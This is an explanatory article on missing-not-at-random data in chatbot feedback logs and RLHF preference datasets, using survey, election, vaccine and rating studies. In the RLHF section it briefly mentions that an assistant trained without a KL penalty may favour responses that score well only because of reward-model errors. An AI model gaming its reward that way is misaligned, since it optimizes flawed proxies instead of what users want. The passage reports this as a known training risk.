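# Missing-not-at-random data and the uneven representation of users in human-feedback datasets

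## Missing data, digital traces and human feedback

Missing data are values that a dataset could have held but does not, such as the result of a blood test that a patient skipped or the income that a survey respondent left blank. Whether such gaps distort a conclusion depends largely on why they arose. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) set out the framework that statisticians still use to reason about this. The difficult case is data *missing not at random*, where the chance of observing a value depends on the value itself. The feedback that people give on AI chatbots' answers is likely to have gaps of this kind, and companies use some of that feedback to train later versions.

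Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to repot an orchid and gets a correct but long-winded answer. The user is mildly dissatisfied and closes the window without clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company's log contains the question, the answer and the time of day, but no record of the user's dissatisfaction.

Let Y be the user's judgement of the answer, with 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied, and let R be the record indicator, which is 1 if the judgement reaches the log and 0 otherwise. The orchid user has Y = 0 and R = 0. The theory assumes that Y has a value even when nobody sees it. The *missingness mechanism* is the process that determines which judgements reach the log. It is written as the probability P(R | Y), or P(R | Y, X) where the log also holds other information X, such as the device or the topic.

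When a log records no feedback on an answer, the user may still have liked it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study *implicit feedback*, which is behaviour that a company reads as a judgement, such as copying an answer. (A thumbs-up is *explicit feedback*, a deliberate judgement.) In their model, a copy appears only if the user likes the answer and is disposed to act on it. Users who dislike the answer leave no copy, but neither do passive users who like it, so treating every uncopied answer as bad would mislabel many satisfied users. The *response propensity*, the probability that a given user records feedback on a given response, also varies with the kind of response. People copy useful factual answers into their notes, but they rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it.

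### Three missingness mechanisms

Data are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when the chance that a value is recorded does not depend on any of the data: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1). If a server fault deletes a random tenth of a company's ratings, the rest are still a random sample of the original ratings.

Data are *missing at random* (MAR) when the chance that a rating is recorded depends only on things the log contains: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X). The name is misleading because the gaps can be highly systematic. Suppose the rating buttons are visible on the desktop site but hidden behind a menu in the phone app, and phone users rate far less. If the log records the device, and satisfied and dissatisfied phone users are equally likely to open the menu, an analyst can compare users on the same type of device.

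Data are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when the chance that a value is recorded depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. The orchid user is an example if delighted and furious users click while mildly dissatisfied ones leave. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives a similar example from opinion research, in which people with weaker opinions respond less often.

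*What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two senses in which authors have used the term. Rubin's condition concerns only the pattern of missing data that actually occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, and an analyst needs this stronger version to show that a method would perform well over repeated samples. A dataset can meet Rubin's condition without meeting the stronger one. If every user happened to leave a rating this week, Rubin's condition holds trivially because nothing is missing, but the stronger condition fails if dissatisfied users were less likely to leave a rating. The stronger condition is the useful one for feedback logs because they keep collecting new data each week.

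### When the mechanism can be ignored

Most analysts would like to model the judgements and forget about R. Rubin worked out when they may. Let f_θ(y) be a model of the judgements, where θ is the thing of interest (the share of satisfied users, say), and let g_φ(r | y) be a model of the missingness mechanism with its own parameter φ. Split the judgements into the observed ones, y_obs, and the missing ones, y_mis. The likelihood of everything the analyst sees, including the pattern of gaps, sums over all the values that the missing judgements might have had:

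L(θ, φ) = ∫ f_θ(y_obs, y_mis) · g_φ(r | y_obs, y_mis) dy_mis

Under MAR, g does not vary with y_mis, so it comes out of the integral:

L(θ, φ) = g_φ(r | y_obs) · ∫ f_θ(y_obs, y_mis) dy_mis

The first factor now contains only φ and the second only θ, so the value of θ that maximizes the second factor also maximizes the whole expression. The analyst can therefore drop the first factor without changing the estimate of θ. Statisticians call such a mechanism *ignorable*.

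The argument also requires θ and φ to be *distinct*, meaning that learning one puts no restriction on the other. In the Bayesian version, the analyst's prior beliefs about the two must be independent. Distinctness would fail if a company displayed its rating box more often when overall satisfaction was lower, because the number of ratings would then be evidence about satisfaction. An analyst who ignored the mechanism would lose that evidence. This failure is fairly benign, since it makes the estimate less precise but does not necessarily bias it.

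Failure of MAR is worse. If dissatisfied users are less likely to leave ratings, g depends on y_mis and has to stay inside the integral, where it makes each missing rating evidence of dissatisfaction. An analyst who drops g maximises a different function, which generally peaks at a different θ. Keeping g requires knowing how the probability of a missing rating depends on satisfaction, and the analyst cannot learn this from the recorded ratings alone.

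Rubin described these as the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the mechanism always leads to correct inferences. For methods that rest on sampling distributions, he also required the observed data to be "observed at random". Together with MAR, this requirement amounts to a form of MCAR, a term that, as Seaman and colleagues point out, does not appear in the 1976 paper. The mechanism can sometimes be ignorable even when MAR fails, as an example in *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) shows.

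*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) studies datasets with several possible patterns of missing values, where MAR imposes a separate restriction on each pattern. It shows that violations of these restrictions can cancel across patterns, and that when they cancel exactly, standard methods built for MAR remain valid for quantities that describe the whole population. With only one incomplete pattern, no cancellation is possible and the paper's condition reduces to MAR. A chatbot log in which each answer either has a thumb rating or does not has only one such pattern, so the result probably does not help with chatbot feedback.

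### What the log records about the user

Whether ratings are MAR or MNAR depends partly on what is logged, not only on how users behave. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms relative to a chosen set of variables, so the same ratings from the same people can be MAR with respect to one set and MNAR with respect to another.

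Suppose a thousand people read the same chatbot answer. Heavy users of the product like the answer's style more than light users do, and 30% of them rate it, compared with 5% of light users. Within each group, satisfied and dissatisfied people are equally likely to rate it.

| | Users | Satisfied | Ratings recorded | Positive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 200 | 160 (80%) | 60 | 48 (80%) |
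| Light users | 800 | 400 (50%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 100 | 68 (68%) |

The raw ratings show 68% satisfaction, but the true figure is 56%. If the company logs usage, it can easily correct the estimate by weighting the heavy raters' 80% and the light raters' 50% by the groups' real sizes, which gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%. This works because the ratings are missing at random (MAR) given usage.

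Removing the usage column from the log makes the data missing not at random (MNAR), even though nobody's behaviour has changed. Of the 560 satisfied people, 68 (about 12%) left a rating, compared with 32 of the 440 dissatisfied people (about 7%). Without the usage column, the chance of a rating being recorded depends on the judgement itself and on nothing else in the log.

Adjusting for logged usage works here only because, within each group, satisfaction doesn't affect whether a user leaves a rating. Suppose that among light users, 7% of the satisfied and 3% of the dissatisfied leave one. The company still logs 60 ratings from heavy users and 40 from light users, but 28 of those 40 are positive. The raw figure rises to 76%, and adjusting for usage lowers it only to 72%. The company cannot distinguish this case from one in which 70% of light users are satisfied.

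*Ignorable or nonignorable?* makes the common recommendation to look for further data that strongly predict which values are missing and add them to the analysis. The same page reports simulations by Collins, Schafer and Kam (2001) in which overlooking such a variable did almost no harm in linear regression, as long as no more than a quarter of the values were missing and the variable's correlation with the outcome was 0.4. That is reassuring for a clinical trial with a few dropouts, but not for a chatbot log in which only a small minority of answers are rated, because far more than a quarter of the ratings are missing.

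*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that users' unstated goals shape both the questions they ask and the feedback they give, and suggests collecting users' demographics, past interactions or reasons for their choices. Some of this information could turn an MNAR problem into a MAR one, but Mathur and colleagues show that adding a variable can also make MAR fail where it previously held.

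Adjusting for conversation length could bias an average rating that was previously unbiased. Suppose length depends on how hard the task was, which also affects satisfaction, and on how much spare time the user had, which also affects whether they leave a rating. If difficulty and spare time are unrelated, satisfaction is unrelated to whether users leave a rating, and the plain average of the ratings is unbiased. Among long conversations, however, satisfaction and leaving a rating become related, because a user who was short of time but still talked at length probably had a hard task. Mathur and colleagues encountered a real example in a Stockholm health survey, where their analysis indicated that income should be left out of the model and that including it shrank the estimated effects towards zero.

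They advise using variables that are available for everyone and that causally affect either the outcome or its chance of being missing. Except in some special cases, this set is sufficient whenever any set is. Usage qualifies if heavy use makes people more willing to rate. An optional profile questionnaire is less promising because it will also have missing answers, quite possibly from the same users who rarely give ratings.

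### Digital traces

Clicks, copies and ratings are examples of *digital trace data*, which Howison, Wiggins and Crowston (2011), in *Validity Issues in the Use of Social Network Analysis*, defined as records of activity undertaken through an online information system. They wrote that, unlike survey data, traces are found as a by-product of people doing something else, consist of events rather than summaries, and accumulate over time. A trace is therefore indirect evidence of what a person thinks. If a log records that someone copied a paragraph at 14:05, it takes a further argument to conclude that they thought the answer was good, because they may have copied it to show a colleague how bad it was.

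Keusch and Kreuter (2022), in *Digital Trace Data*, think the by-product requirement is too narrow because researchers can also collect traces by design, for instance by asking volunteers to install a tracking app. Thumbs buttons fall somewhere in between, since the company adds them to gather opinions but doesn't control who presses them. Keusch and Kreuter also warn that the volume of trace data makes it easy to overlook the people and behaviours that left no traces. Survey researchers start with a list of the people they meant to reach, so they can count the refusals, whereas a log of ratings alone contains only the people who rated. Chatbot companies also keep the conversations that drew no reaction, which helps somewhat, but they have no data on people who tried the product once, disliked it and never came back.

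### From feedback to a trained assistant

Developers use human judgements to shape model behaviour mainly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). RLHF uses a *preference dataset*, a collection of human judgements of AI responses, usually in the form "for this prompt, response A is better than response B".

Such judgements come from both paid annotators and ordinary users. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, while many products also show users two answers side by side or offer thumbs buttons. Some companies train on users' clicks and others use them only to evaluate models, but little of this is public. R behaves differently for the two groups. Paid annotators are hired to judge the pairs they are shown, whereas users can skip judging altogether and, as *Users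 as Annotators* (2025) notes, have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge consistently. Both groups can choose only among the answers they see, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that engaging with an answer does not necessarily mean endorsing it.

A user who gives a thumbs-up rates one answer without comparing it to another. To train on these ratings, developers can pair a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same prompt, or use methods that accept single judgements.

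The next step is to train a *reward model*, which assigns a number r(x, a) to each response a to a prompt x, higher for responses people would like more. Nobody observes these numbers directly, so developers infer them from the comparisons, nearly always with the *Bradley–Terry model*:

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Lambert stresses that only these differences matter. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged.

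In practice the reward model is a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over the n comparisons in the dataset:

Loss = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A comparison that the model gets right by a margin of 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum, while one it gets wrong by the same margin adds about 2.13 and has a much larger effect on the parameters.

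This loss is a negative log-likelihood that does not include R. It sums only over recorded comparisons, so a developer who minimises it ignores the missingness mechanism in the sense Rubin analysed. Because the loss conditions on the prompt and the two responses, the chance of recording a comparison can depend on them without violating MAR. In principle, it does no harm if people rate answers about code more often than answers about poetry, provided the model can represent preferences in both. MAR fails when, for a given prompt and pair of responses, the chance of recording the comparison depends on which response the person preferred, or on something about the person that affects the preference and is missing from the model's inputs. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the process that generates alignment data as often selective, which makes it hard to establish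 what the data can determine.

Finally, developers train the assistant itself to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write the objective as

maximise E[r(x, a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the assistant, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, and π_ref is the assistant before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the assistant may come to favour responses that are no better but score well because of errors in the reward model. Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the assistant to the comparisons in one step. These methods learn from the same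 recorded comparisons, so they also lack the orchid user's opinion.

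## Why the recorded data cannot reveal the bias, and how large it can be

In the example of heavy and light users, the company could not tell whether 50% or 70% of its light users were satisfied, because both rates would have produced the same log. A log ten times as long would have been just as ambiguous. Any incomplete dataset can have this problem, and splitting the joint distribution of the judgement Y and the record indicator R into its parts shows why.

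### Two ways to factor the joint distribution

A *selection model* writes the joint distribution as

P(Y, R) = P(Y) · P(R | Y)

and a *pattern-mixture model* writes it as

P(Y, R) = P(R) · P(Y | R)

The selection model follows the order of events, describing first the users' judgements Y and then the missingness mechanism P(R | Y), the probability that a judgement is recorded or missing given what it is. The pattern-mixture model groups users by whether they left a record and describes the judgements within each group.

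The two are equivalent, but the pattern-mixture version makes it easier to see what the log lacks. With enough data, a company can learn how many users rate and how satisfied the raters are, as precisely as it likes. It has no data on how satisfied the silent users are, and overall satisfaction depends on them:

P(Y = 1) = P(R = 1) · P(Y = 1 | R = 1) + P(R = 0) · P(Y = 1 | R = 0)

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the kind available, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Overall satisfaction is not identified here unless the company assumes something about the silent users. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) gives the example of a survey in which the very rich and the very poor are reluctant to reveal their incomes. Even infinitely many responses would not determine the true distribution of income.

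Selection models can make it hard to notice that the recorded data cannot reveal the bias. With star ratings, for example, an analyst might assume that satisfaction follows a bell curve and that each extra star multiplies the odds of leaving a rating by a fixed factor. Such a model can produce a single estimate of overall satisfaction, but the estimate depends on assumptions about unrecorded judgements that the analyst cannot confirm from the recorded ratings.

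### Every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that for any MNAR model fitted to incomplete data, there is a MAR model that fits the observed data exactly as well. An analyst therefore cannot tell which assumption is correct by fitting a model under each and keeping the one that fits better.

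Their proof constructs the MAR model. It starts by rewriting the fitted MNAR model in pattern-mixture form, where r is the pattern of gaps:

f(y_obs | r) · f(r) · f(y_mis | y_obs, r)

The last factor describes the missing values of people with a particular pattern of gaps, and the observed data provide no information about it. The construction replaces it with a distribution that ignores the pattern, so people with the same observed values get the same predictions for their missing ones. In a log that contains only thumbs ratings, this gives silent users the same satisfaction rate as the raters. The resulting model is MAR. To compute how well either model fits, the analyst integrates over the missing values. The last factor integrates to 1 in both models, so their likelihoods are identical.

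Suppose 1,000 users read an answer, of whom 90 click thumbs-up, 30 click thumbs-down and 880 do nothing. Here are three mechanisms that would produce these counts:

| Mechanism | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Satisfied users in total | Expected thumbs-up | Expected thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups rate equally often | 12% | 12% | 750 | 90 | 30 |
| Satisfied users rate more often | 18% | 6% | 500 | 90 | 30 |
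| Dissatisfied users rate more often | 10% | 30% | 900 | 90 | 30 |

All three mechanisms fit the recorded data perfectly, yet they imply satisfaction rates of 75%, 50% and 90%. The equal-rates mechanism is the MAR counterpart of the other two. Without assumptions about the silent users, the company can say only that satisfaction lies between 9% (if all of them were dissatisfied) and 97% (if all of them were satisfied).

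Statisticians have nevertheless published tests of MAR against MNAR. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that these tests are valid only if the MNAR model used as the alternative is correct, which analysts cannot establish from the data. Extra data can help. *Missing at Random or Not* (Duan, 2020) develops a test for analysts who have an *instrumental variable*, an additional variable that they assume is related to the judgements and the gaps only in certain ways.

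Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey of about 2,000 people, taken a month before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence. The government wanted to know what share of people would turn out and vote yes, but many respondents answered "don't know" to one or more questions. Counting every "don't know" as a no gave 69%, and counting every one as a yes gave 90%. A model that assumed MAR gave 89%, while an earlier MNAR analysis gave 78%. Several MNAR models fit the observed answers perfectly but gave widely different estimates of the missing ones.

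In the plebiscite, the share was 88.5%, very close to the MAR estimate. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using MAR as the main analysis. But this is one case, and most people in it had answered the questions. Researchers also needed the vote to learn which estimate was right, and a chatbot company has no equivalent.

### The data defect correlation

The recorded data cannot reveal the bias, but simple algebra shows what its size depends on. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error in an average computed from recorded data.

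Take a population of N users, of whom n leave a record, and let f = n/N be the recorded fraction. Write E for an average over all N users, whether or not they left a record. The average of the recorded judgements is then E(RY)/E(R), and E(R) is simply f. The error is

recorded mean − true mean = E(RY)/f − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R)E(Y)] / f = Cov(R, Y) / f

A covariance equals a correlation times the two standard deviations. Because R is always 0 or 1 and has mean f, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of Y and ρ for the correlation between R and Y gives

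recorded mean − true mean = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ

Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is positive when people with higher values of Y are more likely to leave a record, and zero when recording is unrelated to Y. The formula requires no assumptions about probability and holds for any dataset, provided the recorded values are accurate.

In the three rows of the table above, ρ is 0, 0.18 and −0.18. An analyst cannot estimate ρ from the log because everyone who left a rating has R = 1, and a correlation needs variation in both variables. If the analyst could estimate ρ, they could use the formula to calculate the error and subtract it to get the true mean.

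The formula also yields an *effective sample size*, the number of people who, if chosen at random and all persuaded to answer, would give an equally accurate average. The mean of a random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m, as long as m is small compared with the population. Setting this equal to the squared error of the recorded mean gives

σ²/n_eff = ρ² · (1 − f)/f · σ², and so n_eff ≈ f/(1 − f) · 1/ρ²

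*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this differs from the effective sample size survey researchers usually calculate, which accounts for the extra variance from unequal weights but not for selection bias.

The number of records n enters the formula only through the fraction f. Meng considers a dataset covering half of the eligible voters in the United States, about 115 million people, with a correlation of 0.05. Most researchers would call that correlation negligible, but it reduces the effective sample size to 400.

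The result seems less strange given how small ρ is in a random sample. Under simple random sampling, the expected value of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), so for 231 million eligible voters ρ is typically around 0.00005. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, nothing makes ρ shrink as the population grows. The usual confidence interval still narrows as n increases, but around the wrong value, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

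Size does help once the data cover nearly everyone. With ρ = 0.005, a dataset covering 80% of the population has an effective size of 160,000. Logs of chatbot feedback usually cover only a small fraction of the population.

### Election polls and vaccine surveys

An analyst can calculate ρ once the true average is known, as it is after an election. Meng used the 2016 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 American adults. The organisers drew most respondents from panels of volunteers and matched them to a representative sample. Meng took the 35,829 respondents whom public records confirmed as voters and compared their stated choices with the result in each state.

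The state correlations centred on zero for Clinton's supporters and close to −0.005 for Trump's, which means Trump's supporters were less likely to report their choice. The usual 95% confidence interval for Trump's share contained the actual result only in Hawaii, Vermont and Washington, D.C., all places with few voters.

Meng then imagined pooling all the polls from the last weeks of the campaign, which he roughly guessed covered 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. If the pool had the same correlation, its effective size would be (0.01/0.99)/0.005², or about 400. The margin of error would be about 5 percentage points, whereas the standard calculation gives 0.06. In a tied race, this correlation would arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters responded, compared with 1.05% of everyone else.

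A correlation of the same size produces a larger error in a single survey, which reaches a much smaller fraction of voters than this imaginary pool. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for the 2024 election with the same survey series, which had 60,000 respondents that year. The correlation for Trump's supporters was −0.0030 among confirmed voters, compared with a more precise figure of −0.0045 for 2016. Chooi also used all respondents to calculate an effective sample size for each state, which ranged only from 12 to 27, although the actual samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people. Texas, with the largest sample, had an effective size of 19, while Wyoming, with 88 respondents, had 17.

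Chooi also used the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote share from 13 percentage points to 5. A past benchmark can therefore help correct later data if people's response habits persist, but someone must have measured the true values at least once.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided another benchmark by counting COVID-19 vaccinations. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose with estimates from three online surveys from January to May 2021.

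| Survey | Responses | Recruitment | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | Random samples of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to a random sample of households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per wave | Panel recruited by post from address lists, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4 points |

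Both large surveys overestimated vaccine uptake, and their confidence intervals were far too narrow to include the CDC figure. The small survey's intervals contained it in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was less than 10.

Weighting did not remove the bias. The Facebook survey's weights did not include education, and its weighted sample still underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census survey weighted by education and race but still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Axios–Ipsos survey using only the age and gender variables from the Facebook survey's weights, it overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. This suggests that careful recruitment mattered more than the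 choice of weights.

The same pattern appeared in India. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) compared the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses a week, with a telephone survey of about 2,700 people. The Facebook survey was wrong by 25 to 45 points and the telephone survey by 5 to 20. The Indian Facebook survey had a smaller correlation than the American one (0.004 compared with 0.008) but a larger error, because it reached a much smaller fraction of the population.

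Some of the error in these surveys may come from inaccurate answers rather than from who responded. Two of the Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), replied to an early version of the vaccine study in *Big data, big problems*. They imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. Even if the sample were perfectly random, an analyst who calculated ρ from the error would find a large correlation. Bradley and colleagues accept that their ρ includes errors of every kind, and that it is then not strictly a correlation. Their effective sample sizes still measure how inaccurate the estimates were, but not how much of the inaccuracy came from selection. Chatbot ratings have the same problem if some users click thumbs-up out of politeness.

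### A worked example with chatbot feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI assistant gave a "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. That reaction can express only approval, so suppose that a company has buttons for both approval and disapproval, and that users react to 0.1% of responses. Suppose also that users are satisfied with half of all responses and are twice as likely to react to those as to the others.

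Out of a million responses, half satisfy the user. Satisfied users react to 0.133% of responses and dissatisfied users to 0.067%, which produces about 667 positive reactions and 333 negative ones. The recorded satisfaction rate is therefore 67%, although the true rate is 50%.

With σ = 0.5 and √(0.999/0.001) = 31.6, the data defect correlation is

ρ = 0.167 / (31.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0105

and the effective sample size is

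n_eff ≈ (0.001/0.999) / 0.0105² ≈ 9

If everyone asked responded, a random sample of nine users would give the company about as accurate an estimate as the log, and a random sample of a hundred would give a much better one.

Waiting for more reactions would not reduce the bias. With 100 million responses, the company would have 100,000 reactions and would report satisfaction of 67%, plus or minus 0.3 points, but the effective size would still be 9. Persuading a larger share of users to react would not reduce the bias either if satisfied users remained twice as likely to do so. At a reaction rate of 1%, the recorded figure would still be 67% and the effective size 9, although ρ would rise to 0.034.

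Meng shows that the recorded fraction limits how large ρ can be. If only satisfied users reacted, the recorded satisfaction rate would be 100%, yet ρ would be just 0.032. A correlation of 0.01 therefore looks harmless mainly because so few responses get a reaction. The ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users' reaction rates is easier to interpret. If satisfied users reacted only 10% more often than dissatisfied ones, the recorded figure would be 52% and the effective sample size about 440. If they reacted five times as often, the recorded figure would be 83% and the effective sample size about 2. The company cannot learn this ratio from its log, for the same reason that it cannot choose between the three mechanisms in the earlier table.

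### Averages, changes and rankings

All these effective sizes describe how well the data estimate one average. Reinhart and Tibshirani object that their survey had other purposes, such as detecting sudden changes and comparing places. They simulated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the US states by vaccination rate as accurately as the Facebook survey did. The sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. These sizes are well below 250,000 but far above 10.

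Yang and colleagues found something similar for changes over time. The American survey had a median effective sample size of 15 for the level of vaccination and about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next. A roughly constant bias mostly cancels out when one week's estimate is subtracted from the next. Bradley and colleagues counter that both large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. The two findings are compatible because the median error in the weekly change, though only 0.7 percentage points, would add up to about 10 points if repeated in each of the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied.

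A chatbot company can therefore put more trust in a sudden fall in its approval rate than in the rate itself, as long as users' reaction habits have not changed, which a redesigned rating button could cause. A ranking of responses by their share of positive ratings may also be reliable if satisfied users are overrepresented to the same degree for every response. Ranking responses by their number of copies or hearts is riskier because of the differences in response propensity that Wang and colleagues describe.

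## What studies of ratings, reviews and social media found

Researchers cannot tell from a feedback log alone how people's opinions affect their chance of leaving a record. They can find out by collecting opinions that people would otherwise have kept to themselves. They have had radio listeners rate songs picked at random, asked a group of students to review the same CD, surveyed silent members of discussion groups and asked social media users to share their histories.

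Studies of ratings, reviews and social media repeatedly find that people record strong opinions more often than mild ones, that frequent users supply most of the records, and that some people never appear. These patterns only sometimes make data missing not at random (MNAR), and the conditions differ for each pattern.

### Ratings of randomly chosen songs

Listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, could rate the song that was playing from one to five, and their ratings influenced what their personal station played afterwards. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of LaunchCast's American users. They joined the study by clicking a link in the player during three weeks of August and September 2006, and 35,786 people contributed data.

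Participants answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each as a reminder. Most of the analysis covers the 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten songs from the set while using the service normally. The researchers could compare these participants' ratings of the randomly drawn songs with their ratings of songs they had chosen to rate.

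Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the randomly chosen songs than among the songs users chose to rate. The EachMovie, MovieLens and Netflix film datasets also had a far higher proportion of high ratings than the random sample did.

The difference came mainly from which songs had ratings, rather than from people being harsher when they fill in a survey. In about 1,700 cases, a participant happened to be given a song that he or she had rated before, and the old and new ratings agreed well.

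The questionnaire asked participants how often they rated a song, depending on how much they liked it:

| Opinion of the song | Never | Very infrequently | Infrequently | Often | Very often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 7% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 78% |
| Don't like | 5% | 4% | 4% | 23% | 64% |
| Neutral | 2% | 9% | 25% | 27% | 37% |
| Like | 0% | 1% | 1% | 25% | 73% |
| Love | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 94% |

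By their own account, then, listeners were most likely to rate songs they loved, somewhat less likely to rate songs they hated, and least likely to rate songs they felt neutral about. When asked directly, 65% said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. These are people's impressions of their own habits, and "very often" may mean different things to different listeners, but it is hard to see why so many would report this effect if it did not exist.

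### Hearing a song and choosing to rate it

A song got a rating only if the listener heard it and then chose to rate it. The questionnaire concerns only the choice to rate, whereas the comparison with random songs combines the effects of both steps.

Marlin and colleagues caution that differing distributions do not prove that the ratings are MNAR. Suppose a station plays more jazz to listeners who have rated several jazz tracks highly. The database will then contain mostly favourable ratings of jazz from people who like it, while a random sample would also include ratings from people who dislike it. Yet the chance of a jazz track getting a rating may depend only on the listener's earlier ratings, which are in the database. In that case, the ratings are missing at random (MAR) for a model that uses each listener's other ratings, even though the overall distribution of ratings is badly distorted.

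The missing-at-random (MAR) assumption fails when people choose to rate a song because they love it, since their opinion then determines whether a rating is recorded. It can also fail when they seek out or avoid songs for reasons the service doesn't log. The researchers regard the questionnaire and the rating comparison together as compelling evidence against MAR. That seems right, but the case depends heavily on the questionnaire.

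To model the missing ratings, Marlin and colleagues used data from 400 participants to estimate how likely the database was to contain a listener's rating of a song, depending on what the listener thought of it. The estimate was 22.5% for a song the listener considered worth five stars, 2.7% for three stars and 1.4% for one star. A five-star opinion was therefore about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion.

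The choice to rate can hardly explain a gap of that size if 94% of listeners rate loved songs very often and 78% rate hated ones very often. Nor does it explain the middle of the scale. Listeners said they were more likely to rate a hated song than a neutral one, but a three-star opinion was about twice as likely to be in the database as a one-star opinion. The natural explanation is that stations seldom played songs their listeners hated, although listeners may also have exaggerated how often they rated bad songs. A reminder to rate every song would have corrected only the choice to rate, and the database would still have contained few opinions of songs that were never played.

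### Strong opinions leave more records

Product reviews also involve two steps, since people first buy a product and then decide whether to review it. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007) collected more than four million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos for *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?* Between 72% and 78% of the reviews in each category gave four or five stars. For about 90% of the products with at least 20 reviews, a statistical test rejected a distribution with a single peak. The typical shape is a J, with a small peak at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five.

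To test whether extreme ratings are common because most customers really do love or hate what they buy, the researchers gave one music CD to 66 students and asked all of them to review it on a website resembling Amazon's. Sixty did. Their ratings had a single peak in the middle, and only about 10% were one or five stars. On Amazon, more than 60% of the reviews of the same CD were one or five stars, with almost half at five. The average rating was 3.12 among the students and 3.54 on Amazon.

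Hu and colleagues attribute the J-shaped distribution to two causes: people who expect to dislike a CD don't buy it (*purchasing bias*), and buyers with moderate opinions don't bother to review it (*under-reporting bias*). The students in their experiment chose neither the CD nor whether to review it, which removed both biases at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from each. The experiment was also small, with only about two students giving the CD five stars, and students may have different tastes from the people who buy that kind of music. Students who felt more passionate about their opinions also said they would be more willing to post them on Amazon, a result that bears only on under-reporting bias.

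Under-reporting is MNAR almost by definition, because the rating a customer would give affects whether the customer gives it. It could be MAR only if the platform held other information that fully accounted for the link, for instance if every furious hotel guest were furious about a fault that the hotel had already logged. It need not distort the average, however. Suppose 100 customers would give a product the following ratings, and those at the extremes are three times as likely to post:

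| Stars | Customers | Chance of posting | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The average review is 3 stars, the same as the average opinion, but 43% of the reviews are extreme, compared with 20% of the opinions. In the terms of the previous section, the data defect correlation is zero for the number of stars and positive for whether an opinion is extreme. These reviews would therefore overstate how divided customers are. Purchasing bias makes the real reviews lopsided and raises their average.

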